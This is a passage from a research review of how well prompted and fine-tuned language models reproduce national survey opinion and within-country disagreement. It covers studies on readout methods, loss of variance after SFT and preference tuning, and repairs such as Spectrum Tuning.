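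The difference between a model's scores for two countries doesn't depend on the constant, so it is better evidence. In Hofstede's data, France scores 28 points higher than the United States on power distance, which measures how far people accept that power is unequal. Six of the eight models put France level with or below the United States. This confirms that scale alone doesn't explain the failure on France.

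In the same comparison, GPT-5 was very responsive on Japan but exaggerated a real difference between Japan and the United States. Japan's published score for individualism is 45 points below the American one, but GPT-5 put it 92 points below. On indulgence, the real gap is 26 points and GPT-5's was 102. Luther and Brown also conclude that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 seem to have moved too far.

In the study of everyday norms, every model made the opposite error, predicting less variation between societies than the survey had measured. The task may explain the difference. The study's main prompt was to predict the average answer of the survey's participants, while Luther and Brown asked models to play one average person. A model may pick whatever seems most typical of the country when playing a person, but stay close to the middle when predicting an average.

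Both errors could arise if naming a country makes a model rely on one general idea of its people. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) sets out what this would imply for the European Social Survey, which covers many European countries. Naming the country should improve the match in one large step, adding the respondent's age, education or other details should then help little, and naming the wrong country should make the match worse. As its title indicates, the paper favours this explanation. The explanation would also account for the weak results in Britain and Canada, if a model's general idea of these countries is too vague to improve on its default answers.

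### Responding less, or only responding badly

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all changed their answers when the prompt named a country, and changed them more when it explicitly asked for that country's view. Heavy preference fine-tuning evidently did not make these models ignore country prompts or limit them to one outlook.

These tests can't show whether tuning made the models respond less than they otherwise would have. The shift of 0.26 for GPT-5.4 could be larger or smaller than the shift in its base model, which OpenAI has not released. The tests also can't show how tuning affected fidelity. Tuning might have caused GPT-5's exaggerated picture of Japan, or the base model might have had it already.

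Comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of tuning either. Claude gained less from forecasting than Gemini did, but the two models differ in training text, size and tuning, and any of these could be the reason. Luther and Brown could have compared the base and tuned versions of at least one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, because its base version is public, but they tested only the tuned version.

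The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Durmus and colleagues, who had access to Anthropic's models during training. They compared versions with different amounts of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. They mention this in a footnote without figures and don't say whether it also holds when the prompt names a country. If it does, the amount of RLHF had little effect on how well that model matched national opinion, but the effect of the earlier SFT would still be unknown.

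## Whether steered answers keep the disagreement within a country

A model told to answer for a country can reproduce the average answer there and still misrepresent how much its people disagree. Some of the studies above could not have detected this because they used Hofstede's dimension scores or positions on the map of cultural values, which come from average answers.

### Matching an average and matching a distribution

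In a made-up example, the people of a country rate a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Nearly all of them choose 1 or 5. Three models answer on their behalf.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation | TVD to the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 45% | 3.0 | 1.90 | – |
| Model A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.0 | 0 | 0.90 |
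| Model B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.0 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 60% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 30% | 2.4 | 1.80 | 0.15 |

Model A matches the average exactly, but with an answer that only one person in ten gave. Model C is the only one of the three whose answers show a polarised country, but a researcher who compared only averages would rank it last because its average is off by 0.6.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, found that real models also give answers that vary too little. They put World Values Survey questions to recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B, for ten countries and territories from Iceland to Ghana. When prompted with a country, the models gave answers that varied far less than those of real respondents, and model size had no clear effect on how well the answers matched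 the national averages. The prompt asked for an average or typical person, which may explain some of the narrowness. But the answers were still too uniform when the prompts instead described the values of many individual respondents. The researchers then widened the distributions mathematically while holding each average fixed, which brought the spread much closer to that of real respondents.

### Why good guesses about individuals vary too little

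Many researchers now simulate a country person by person. They give the model a short profile of each survey respondent, ask for that person's answer, and pool the results. This can't reproduce the full spread if the model gives its best single guess each time. For an answer Y and a profile X, the variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Disagreement within a country includes both the variation between the average answers of people with different profiles and the disagreement among people who share a profile. A model that gives one best guess per profile loses all of the second part. If profiles explain 10% of the variance, guesses that exactly matched each profile's average would have only about 32% of the human standard deviation (the square root of 0.10).

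*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that conventional supervised models trained to predict survey answers also lose variance, so some loss of variance is not a sign of damage from fine-tuning. The language models in the study predicted individuals less accurately than the supervised models, but the variety in their answers was more realistic.

### Individual differences under a demographic profile

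Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested seven tuned models on 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and 55 questions. Each respondent's profile gave their age, education, occupation, social class, immigration status and continent, but not their country, so the study tests demographic cues in general.

Three of the study's five measures are relevant here:

- **Value alignment accuracy** is the correlation between the model's answers for a person and that person's real answers, averaged over people.
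- **The homogenisation rate** is the share of people for whom the model's answers lie closer to the centre of their demographic group than their own answers do. Real people score about 50% when another member of the group stands in for the model.
- **The variance ratio**, a supporting measure in the study, is the standard deviation of the model's answers within a group, divided by that of the people in it.

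| | Accuracy, no profile → profile | Homogenisation rate | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 → 0.494 | 28.0% | 0.581 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 → 0.605 | 55.3% | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 → 0.550 | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 → 0.617 | 83.2% | 0.565 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 → 0.614 | 66.9% | 1.037 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 → 0.606 | 79.8% | 0.573 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 → 0.613 | 80.8% | 0.554 |

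The profile improved accuracy in five of the seven models, but in six of them the answers varied less within groups than real people's answers do. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gain accuracy by replacing individuals with group stereotypes.

The homogenisation rate only weakly supports that conclusion. The best guess from only a person's age, education and similar details is near the centre of the group, so even a perfect forecaster with those details would probably score far above 50%. A low rate can also reflect inaccurate answers. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest rate but also the lowest accuracy with a profile, so its answers were probably just further from everyone's. The variance ratio better indicates whether pooled answers could stand in for a population, and most of these models fall well short on that measure.

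The effect of model size also depends on the measure. The homogenisation rate rises with size in both the Llama and Qwen families, so Zhong and colleagues say that larger models stereotype more. But the variance ratio also rises, which means the larger models preserved more of the variation within groups.

The same conflict appears in their test of conversations. When the demographic facts came from a chat about careers or investments, the average homogenisation rate fell from 66.2% to 43.8%, which the researchers interpret as a partial reversal of stereotyping. But the variance ratio also fell in six of the seven models, all but GPT-5.1, meaning that their answers became less varied within groups.

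### Agreement by topic

Cultural consensus theory is a method from anthropology for estimating how much a group shares one set of answers. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied it to 146 World Values Survey questions in ten countries. For each country, they gave ten models six differently worded country prompts and compared the resulting 60 sets of answers with those of real respondents.

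The method correlates the answers of every pair of respondents and calculates how much of the variance in the correlation matrix the first principal component explains. If every pair among N respondents had the same correlation ρ, this share would be ρ + (1 − ρ)/N, which is close to ρ when N is large. The excess agreement in the table is the models' share minus the people's, so a positive figure means that the models' answers were more alike than people's are.

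The method also estimates a consensus answer to each question by averaging the answers, giving more weight to respondents who agree with the rest. Consensus consistency is the proportion of questions on which the models' consensus, rounded to the nearest option, matches the people's. The first figure in each cell is for five ethnically diverse countries (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States), and the second is for five more homogeneous ones (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands).

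| | Consensus consistency | Excess agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 1.00 / 0.80 | +0.167 / +0.176 |
| Corruption | 0.80 / 0.88 | +0.228 / +0.121 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 / 0.48 | +0.202 / +0.150 |
| Security | 0.77 / 0.37 | +0.080 / −0.071 |
| Ethical values | 0.34 / 0.50 | −0.101 / −0.216 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 / 0.36 | −0.031 / −0.305 |

On religion and corruption, the models usually reached the same consensus as the public but agreed on it too strongly. On science and technology, they agreed with one another, but often on different answers from the public's. The models agreed more than people did on 10 of the 12 topics in the diverse countries and on 8 in the homogeneous ones.

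Happiness and well-being shows the opposite pattern, and it is the only topic where the difference between the two groups of countries was statistically reliable. Its questions ask whether a family has gone without food, medicine or shelter. Most people in Germany or Japan presumably answer "never", and the models failed to match this very strong agreement.

These figures are weak evidence of whether any one model preserves disagreement. Each model gave one answer per prompt, at temperature 0, so the variety comes from differences between models and between wordings, neither of which represents the variety among Peruvians. Pothugunta and Lalor also find more agreement in larger models, but larger models may just be less sensitive to rewording. Consensus consistency also has the weakness described at the start of this section. Because the consensus answer is an average, a model would score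 well by answering 3 on a question that splits the public between 1 and 5.

### Training a model on survey answers

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) studied the effects of fine-tuning models on survey answers to improve their match with particular countries. They took six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, all already tuned by their developers, and used SFT to train them on the World Values Survey answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries. They then tested the models on 80 other respondents per country, using 31 questions. The prompts gave each respondent's country, region, age, sex, education, class and marital status.

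Both of their main scores use "soft accuracy". On a question with n ordered options, two answers a and b have a similarity of

1 − |a − b| / (n − 1)

and on other questions the similarity is 1 if they are the same and 0 if not. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the people it simulates. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers for people from *different* countries. Both are on a scale of 0 to 100.

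Training raised alignment in all six models, by up to 11.9 points in Mistral 7B, but cut diversity sharply.

| | Before survey training | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 17.5 to 31.2 | 3.9 to 10.0 | 37.9 |
| Options used per question | 2.06 to 2.66 | 1.06 to 1.65 | 3.61 |
| Answers matching the most common human answer | 39% to 42% | 48% to 58% | 50% |

The diversity score mainly measures how much answers change with the persona, including its country, but it also puts an upper limit on how much answers differ within a country. If two Jordanian personas each give nearly the same answers as the same Russian persona, they can't differ much from each other, so the average difference within countries is at most twice the diversity score. That limit is between 8 and 20 points after training, but too high to be informative before it.

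The table only partly supports Zhang and colleagues' description of the trained models as anchoring to the majority. Some of the models gave almost the same answer to a question for everyone, but it often wasn't the most common human answer. If it always had been, the last row would be near 100%. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models gave "do not trust very much" every time.

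For the Nigerian group that the models matched worst, training on all 14 countries raised alignment in three models and lowered it in three. Training without the American and Australian answers lowered alignment in all six.

The models always gave their most probable answer, which could exaggerate the collapse. A model that had correctly learned that 55% of people with a certain profile say yes would still answer yes for all of them. Sampling from the model's probabilities would show whether the disagreement had really disappeared, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

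### How much of the loss comes from fine-tuning

Only one of these studies of national spread follows a model from its base version through the separate training stages.

| | Base model | What the study compares |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | none | tuned models before and after SFT on survey answers |
| Zhong and colleagues | none | finished tuned models |
| Pothugunta and Lalor | none named | finished models |
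| Abels and colleagues | none named | finished models |
| Ziaei | Llama 3.1 70B | base, SFT, DPO and final versions, then training on survey answers |

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave each model profiles of World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and asked it to answer six questions as those respondents would. The profiles included nationality, religion and general values. The spread ratio below is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by the standard deviation of people's answers in the same country, so 1 is ideal. The tuned versions are Tülu 3, built on the same Llama base.

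| | Exact answers | Spread ratio, five Western countries | Spread ratio, seven others | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| SFT | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| SFT and DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Final | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

In this model family, the disagreement falls during SFT, before preference fine-tuning. Over all 12 countries, the ratio drops from 1.22 to 0.59 with SFT, then recovers slightly to 0.64 after DPO. The gap between Western and other countries also opens at SFT.

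Ziaei estimates that a perfect guesser with these profiles would have a spread ratio of about 0.31. The base model's ratio was 1.22, and since it gave its most probable answer for each profile, it reacted to details far more than they justify. Its wide spread therefore doesn't show that it had an accurate picture of each country's divisions. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) also urges caution about base models, whose answers in its survey experiments were unstable and often invalid. Invalid answers were rare in Ziaei's test, but the base model received a plain-text prompt and the others a chat prompt, which could explain some of the drop at SFT.

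Still, the base model's pooled answers were the closest to the real distributions of any model tested, although the margins of error overlap. SFT reduced the average error on individual answers from 1.12 to 0.93 points but moved the pooled answers further from the population's.

Training the DPO version further on survey answers raised exact matches to 57.9% and cut the overall spread ratio to 0.50. The ratio was 0.87 for Britain but 0.11 for Nigeria. The ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were all lower than a perfect guesser working from the same profiles would get, so the limits of the profiles can't explain the lost spread. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, this model answered "never" for every respondent, as GPT-4o did. Kenyan respondents' actual answers averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

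Survey training doesn't always have such a strong effect. SFT on the same survey reduced the spread ratio of Qwen 3.5 9B only from 0.73 to 0.68. This may be because Ziaei's profiles describe people's values, which could make that model's answers vary more from person to person than the purely demographic profiles in *Aligned but Flattened* would.

Other studies also find that tuning narrows answers, but together they don't show that one stage is responsible. Hu and colleagues found base models more accurate where people disagree, and Liu, Diab and Fried found that DPO made the statements a model wrote for a persona more alike. Removing a model's safety training doesn't reliably restore the variety. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, doing so raised the variance ratio of OpenAI's gpt-oss from 0.85 to 0.90 but lowered that of Gemma 3 from 0.67 to 0.45.

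## How far the measurements can be trusted

Some studies find that preference fine-tuning makes a model's answers match a population's much less closely, while others find that it improves the match in larger models. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers turn a model's output into a distribution of answers.

### Three ways to read a distribution

Researchers can take a model's answers from the probabilities of the option letters, from counts of many sampled replies, or from percentages that the model writes out (a verbalised distribution). If each reply is a single letter sampled at temperature 1, the counts approach the letter probabilities as the number of replies grows. The written percentages can differ greatly from both.

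*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting a distribution from a model, using five tuned models. In the first test, the prompt stated a biased coin's probability of heads, and the model had to simulate a flip. The probabilities the model assigned to heads and tails were far from the stated ones. The odds it wrote out were much closer, and so were the proportions when it wrote 30 flips in a row.

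The tests used 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, 100 from Pew polls of Americans and a new set about which books people would read. The prompt named the target group and, in half of the tests, also gave real percentages for five similar questions. The table shows the mean total variation distance (TVD) from the group's real answers. A uniform guess scores 0.363.

| Mean TVD | Letter probabilities | Letter probabilities, adjusted temperature | String of 30 answers | Verbalised |
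|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Haiku | – | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| Claude Opus | – | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

When scored by letter probabilities, the first three models look much worse than a uniform guess, which uses no information about the groups. When the models write percentages instead, all five beat the uniform guess, and GPT-4 moves from worst to best among the first three.

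Adjusting the temperature removed most of the excess error for the two OpenAI models, so their main fault was overconfidence. It hardly reduced Llama's error. A very high temperature would have made Llama's answer options nearly equally probable, leaving an error near 0.363, so the chosen temperature was probably a poor fit for these questions.

The strings of 30 answers fall in between. Even a perfect sampler would score 0.115 with only 30 draws, so some of the gap between the last two columns is due to chance. A model writing a string can also use its earlier answers to balance later ones, which it can't do when each answer is a separate reply.

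Meister and colleagues recommend that researchers ask a model for percentages and draw simulated respondents from them with an ordinary random sampler. However, a good verbalised score shows only that the model can estimate other people's opinions. On the American and book questions, crowd workers asked for the same estimates had an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4.

### How much of the damage is a readout effect

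Meister and colleagues tested no base models, so we can't tell from their figures how much tuning raised the error. Hu and colleagues come closer to measuring this. They scored several tuned models both by letter probabilities and by written percentages, to justify using the first method for base models and the second for tuned ones in SimBench. Every tuned model did much better with percentages, and many scored far below zero with letter probabilities.

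If Hu and colleagues had used letter probabilities throughout, they would probably have concluded that tuning harms large models too. Sorensen and colleagues used letter probabilities for both kinds of model in their country test, and this method is the least favourable to tuned models. The worse match they found after tuning is therefore poor evidence that tuning removed information about countries.

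Some of the loss from fine-tuning remains even when models write out percentages, which is a better measure than their letter probabilities. In SimBench, every tuned model under 10 billion parameters that wrote out percentages scored below its base version, and base models of all sizes tended to do better than tuned ones on the most divided questions. When Sorensen and colleagues had base and tuned models write out percentages for a country after seeing examples, the base models also had the lower loss. But letter probabilities are the right measure for anyone who samples individual replies as simulated respondents, because they describe the replies the model will actually give.

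SimBench's comparison of base and tuned models is biased towards the tuned ones, because Hu and colleagues chose the better of two readout methods for the tuned models but reported only one for the base models.

The prompt template also matters. The base models that Sorensen and colleagues tested put only about half of their probability on valid answers. In SimBench, where the prompt ends with an open bracket, even a Qwen base model with 0.5 billion parameters put 98% of its probability on valid answers. The large share of unusable replies from base models may therefore be avoidable.

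### Base models that answer almost evenly

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. They first measured how strongly each model favours the letter A:

A-bias = P(model picks "A" when the option order is random) − 1/k

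Here k is the number of options, and an unbiased model scores 0. All the models were substantially biased, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer, and tuned models were about as biased as base ones. Swapping the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 seem to represent a mostly male or a mostly female population.

The researchers then averaged each model's answers over many option orders. After averaging, base models of all sizes gave nearly equal probabilities to every option on every question. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were still nearer to an even split on 19 of the 25 questions.

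The census questions ask about facts such as health insurance, and the prompts named no population, so the results are weak evidence about steering. But they do raise doubt about whether base models match opinion as well as they seem to. If a country splits 50/30/15/5 over four options, a model that gives each option 25% has a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.094 with base-2 logarithms. This equals base Gemma's average in Sorensen and colleagues' country test, so base Gemma may have matched national opinion no better than a model that ignored the questions.

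Flat answers can't explain all of the base models' success, though. Given a person's earlier answers, base Gemma predicted the next one clearly better than assigning equal probability to each of eight options would.

Flat answers also distort comparisons between countries, because a model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options looks closest to whichever population is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern on the Pew and World Values Survey questions that Durmus and colleagues had used, which cover about 60 national populations. If Nigerians' answers are more evenly spread than Americans', this could explain why Ryan and colleagues' base models started out closer to Nigeria.

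### Format, wording and tone

The size of these effects varies between models. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) reports a large effect of option order in Llama 2 7B and no statistically reliable one in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Larger and newer models also change their answers when the format of a question changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four ordered options. They reversed the order of the options, or changed whether the model had to reply with a number or with the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between the 15 countries compared, which was 0.114.

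That benchmark doesn't show that format hides the effect of a country prompt. If reversing the options raises a model's answers for Jordan and Brazil by the same amount, the answers match each country's opinion more or less closely than before, but the difference between the two sets of answers stays the same. However, Khan and colleagues tested steering separately and conclude that even optimised prompts produced erratic answers unlike those of people. They also found that how well a model matched a culture on a few of Hofstede's dimensions did little to predict how well it matched on others. When they repeated an earlier study of models' preferences but added an option to be indifferent, its main findings didn't replicate.

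*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* repeats Tao and colleagues' map with 12 models and 30 prompts, which combine three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". None of the prompts names a country. For each model and question, the paper calculates a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The first term in the numerator is the standard deviation of the answers when only the random seed changes, and the second is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts. The denominator is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. For GPT-4o it exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, and for the smaller GPT-4o mini on two.

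Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units on the map but Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.1. For comparison, Tao and colleagues found that naming a country brought GPT-4o's answers 0.85 units closer to the average country.

The ratio is a limited test of steerability because its "signal" is the difference between models. It shows whether researchers can tell two models apart, not whether one model's answers differ between Jordan and Japan. It probably also overstates the noise in GPT-4o, because OpenAI's models answered the 30 prompts with random sampling, which adds noise to both terms of the numerator.

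Averaging over prompts removes much of the noise. GPT-4o's average position under the neutral prompts was within half a unit of the position Tao and colleagues reported for GPT, and every model that could be placed on the map leaned Western. Readers can therefore be fairly confident in the general Western tilt, but not in any single model's exact position.

Counting changed answers can exaggerate how unstable a model's answers are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer under 25 of 29 alternative prompts when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, but the standard deviation was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

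Refusals are a separate problem. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model tuned for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Researchers who drop these questions lose some of the ones on which countries differ most. If safety training causes the refusals, comparing base and tuned models on the remaining questions also misses part of tuning's effect.

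### From questionnaires to concrete situations

A model that matches opinion well on a questionnaire may not do as well on other tasks. The best models in SimBench predicted stated opinions better than they predicted choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. Multiple-choice questions can also miss an ability that shows up in free text, as they did in Dierking and colleagues' experiments.

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, studied how well questionnaires predict people's own judgements. More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in standard value questionnaires. They also responded to concrete situations, more than 6,000 in total, on subjects such as family and work, and said which values they put first in each. The questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic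 to another.

This result concerns people, so it doesn't directly measure whether a model's gains on questionnaires carry over to specific situations. But it implies that a model could match a country's questionnaire answers perfectly and still judge a family dispute differently from most people there. The link between questionnaire answers and such judgments may be stronger in everyday situations, because the researchers chose situations where they expected cultures to differ.

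They also had models imitate the four cultures. Naming the culture brought the answers closer to those of its members, but the answers varied less than people's do and matched some subgroups' answers better than others'. A persona described only as Japanese might therefore represent one age group or region better than the rest of Japan, and a comparison with the national average wouldn't show this.

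### The human side of the comparison

The age of the surveys matters more when comparing older models with newer ones than when comparing a base model with its tuned version. The base and tuned versions share most of their training text, so any change in opinion since the survey should affect both about equally. It may affect older and newer models differently, because their training text can cover different periods.

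Translation causes different problems depending on the cue. Hu and colleagues used English versions of all questions, including those that people had answered in other languages, so that language skills wouldn't affect the scores. Some of the human percentages may therefore reflect wording that the models never saw. In studies of language cues, the wording changes along with the language, so a shift in the answers could come from either. Liu, Kaneko and Chu used official questionnaires, which reduce this problem because people and models answer the same text. Durmus and colleagues used machine translations, which don't have this advantage.

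Published survey results may also be in the training data. Hu and colleagues think this has little effect on SimBench scores, for four reasons. Most of the raw data are in statistical files that web crawlers can't read as text. A model that had seen individual answers would still need to add them up for the right group. Even the best models score about 60 out of 100 on the American polls, which are among the most likely to appear in training text. Scores also rise consistently with model size across many datasets.

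The first two reasons apply to individual records, but survey organisations also publish national percentages, and GlobalOpinionQA lists them by question and country. The third rules out complete memorisation but not partial recall. The fourth doesn't help, because larger models probably memorise more, so recall would also make scores rise with size.

A model that recalls published survey results could easily appear steerable. Prompted with the name "Russia", it would recall the published Russian figure, and larger models would do this better. Recall would probably improve written percentages more than letter probabilities. The same model could then fail on a question that no survey had asked before. SimBench offers weak evidence of recall, since the top models did worse on its narrower groups than on the general population, and figures for those groups are less likely to be in circulation.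 But those groups may also just be harder to predict.

Questions first asked after a model's training ended would be a cleaner test. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey could supply some, if researchers exclude questions repeated from earlier waves.

### What a convincing test would need

A test of how tuning or size affects a model's match with national opinion would need at least the following:

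1. The models share one base model and differ only in training stage, or share one training recipe and differ only in size.
2. Every model answers both by letter probabilities and by written percentages, with a few worked examples so that base models can use either format.
3. The researchers average over option orders and several wordings, and report the variation between them, the refusals and any probability outside the valid options.
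4. The questions cover several countries, including similar ones. Some are newer than the training data, and some call for free text.
5. The scores appear next to those of a uniform guess and of the average answer across countries, since Sukiennik and colleagues found that models' answers for different countries cluster near the middle of the scale.

Researchers also need to check whether the country's name has the right effect. They can do this by comparing the answers for each country with the real opinions of every country:

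G = mean over c of [ mean over d ≠ c of TVD(M_c, P_d) − TVD(M_c, P_c) ]

M_c is the model's answers when the prompt names country c, and P_d is the real profile of country d. G is exactly 0 for a model whose answers don't change with the country named, however flat or accurate they are, because the distances cancel out. In the made-up example of countries A and B at the start, the base model scores 0.07 and the tuned model 0.25. The real populations would also score 0.25, although the tuned model's answers caricature theirs. The test therefore has to report fidelity and within-country spread alongside G.

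## Attempts to keep or restore steerability

Trying to repair fine-tuned models can show whether fine-tuning has to make them worse at matching a population's opinions. If a model can regain its match with national opinion and still be a good assistant, the loss comes from how developers usually fine-tune, and they could avoid it. The loss may be a necessary part of making a good assistant if every repair makes the model a worse one.

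### Spectrum Tuning

The earlier analysis of SFT suggests one repair, which is to train on answers in their true proportions. Sorensen and colleagues built a training method, Spectrum Tuning, around tasks that have no single correct answer. Their training set has about 38,800 sequences, each drawn from one source, such as one American's answers to Pew surveys, one viewer's film ratings or repeated flips of one biased coin. The method works as follows:

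1. Each sequence starts with a short description of the task, followed by examples from the source in random order. An example has an output and, where necessary, an input, such as the survey question.
2. A random fifth of the sequences omit the description.
3. The base model learns to predict each output from everything before it. Descriptions and inputs don't count toward the loss, and neither does the first output if the description is missing.
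4. Training goes through the data only once.

For a description z, inputs x and outputs y, the loss is

L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | z, x₁, y₁, …, xⱼ₋₁, yⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

The model must predict the first output from the description and the question alone, so it minimises its average loss by giving each answer a probability equal to the share of matching people who choose it. If 60% of the people who fit a description say yes, a model that gives "yes" a probability of q has an average loss of −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0.6. The model can lower its loss on later outputs by using the earlier ones, so it also learns to use in-context examples. Training on the data only once matters because a model that saw the same answers many times could memorise them and become overconfident again.

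Sorensen and colleagues kept GlobalOpinionQA and the World Values Survey out of the training data. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from national opinion when the prompt names a country.

| | Base | Ordinary tuning | Spectrum Tuning | Spectrum Tuning, smaller batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 | 0.075 |
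| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 | 0.083 |

In the main experiment, Gemma and Llama matched national opinion better after Spectrum Tuning than their base versions did, and Qwen did about as well as its base version. The researchers suspected that they had trained the models too little, since one pass in batches of 2,048 sequences gives only about 19 updates. With batches of 512, all three models did better than their base versions. The researchers chose this batch size after comparing results on the test tasks, so the last column may be slightly too favourable.

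The Spectrum-tuned models also put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half for the base models. They therefore gain one practical benefit of tuning, keeping to valid answers, without becoming as one-sided as ordinary tuned models. In predicting individual World Values Survey respondents' answers, they were at least as accurate as the base models and had a lower loss in all three model families.

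As with SimBench, a better average match doesn't prove that these models use the country's name. Sorensen and colleagues don't compare the answers for one country with opinion in another, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better steering.

### Why the repair works

Sorensen and colleagues also varied the starting model, the data and the loss. The next table shows the JSD averaged over three model families and seven datasets, including GlobalOpinionQA.

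| Model | Mean JSD |
|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 0.083 |
| Ordinary tuned model | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the base model | 0.069 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the ordinary tuned model | 0.069 |
| Spectrum Tuning with loss on the first output only | 0.067 |
| 3,900 Spectrum sequences | 0.086 |
| 3,900 sequences from tasks that test knowledge or skill | 0.111 |

On average, Spectrum Tuning worked as well starting from the ordinary tuned model as from the base model. This is strong evidence that ordinary tuning had not erased the model's knowledge of these populations. Spectrum Tuning's training data contain no country-level survey results, so a single pass over them could hardly have replaced lost knowledge of many countries' opinions.

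The last two rows suggest one cause of the damage. Training on tasks that mostly have one correct answer made the match worse than the base model's, while training on the same number of Spectrum sequences left it almost unchanged. But the first kind of training produced a value of 0.111, far below the 0.228 after ordinary tuning, so a small amount of such data accounts for only a fraction of the harm.

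Counting only the first output makes the method similar to ordinary SFT, with one question and one answer per training example. This version matched opinion as well as the full method did, so the choice of data seems to matter more than the multi-example format, at least for prompts without examples. It was somewhat worse at learning from examples.

### What Spectrum Tuning gives up

The Spectrum-tuned models are about as capable as their base models, which makes them poor chatbots. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Gemma scored 41% after Spectrum Tuning, 44% as a base model and 81% in Google's tuned version. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares chat replies with those of a reference model, the scores in the same order were 6, 7 and 54. Google's version led by less on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, where the scores were 46%, 45% and 59%.

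Sorensen and colleagues accept that chatting well and matching populations well may be fundamentally in tension, so developers might need a separate model for each purpose. Their results don't settle this, because they tested the capabilities only of models that started from base weights, not of the tuned model that then received Spectrum Tuning. If that model kept most of its chat ability, one model could serve both purposes.

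They trained only models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The resulting models also try to follow any description, even a harmful one, so a developer would have to add safeguards. Adding them with ordinary fine-tuning could bring back some of the one-sidedness.

### Stance-distribution matching

Dierking and colleagues propose a change to preference fine-tuning itself. The developer chooses a target for how often the model should express each outlook, and training maximises reward while keeping the model close to that target. With the notation used for RLHF earlier, the new objective is

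E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1/η) · KL(p_π ‖ q)

Here p_π(s) is the probability that a response expresses outlook s, and q(s) is the target for that outlook. The positive number η sets the strength of the new penalty, and a smaller η keeps the model closer to the target.

Their main result concerns what this penalty changes. Let π* be the best policy under ordinary RLHF, and p* the mix of outlooks it produces. The best policy under the new objective is

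π̂(y) = π*(y) · p̂(s) / p*(s)

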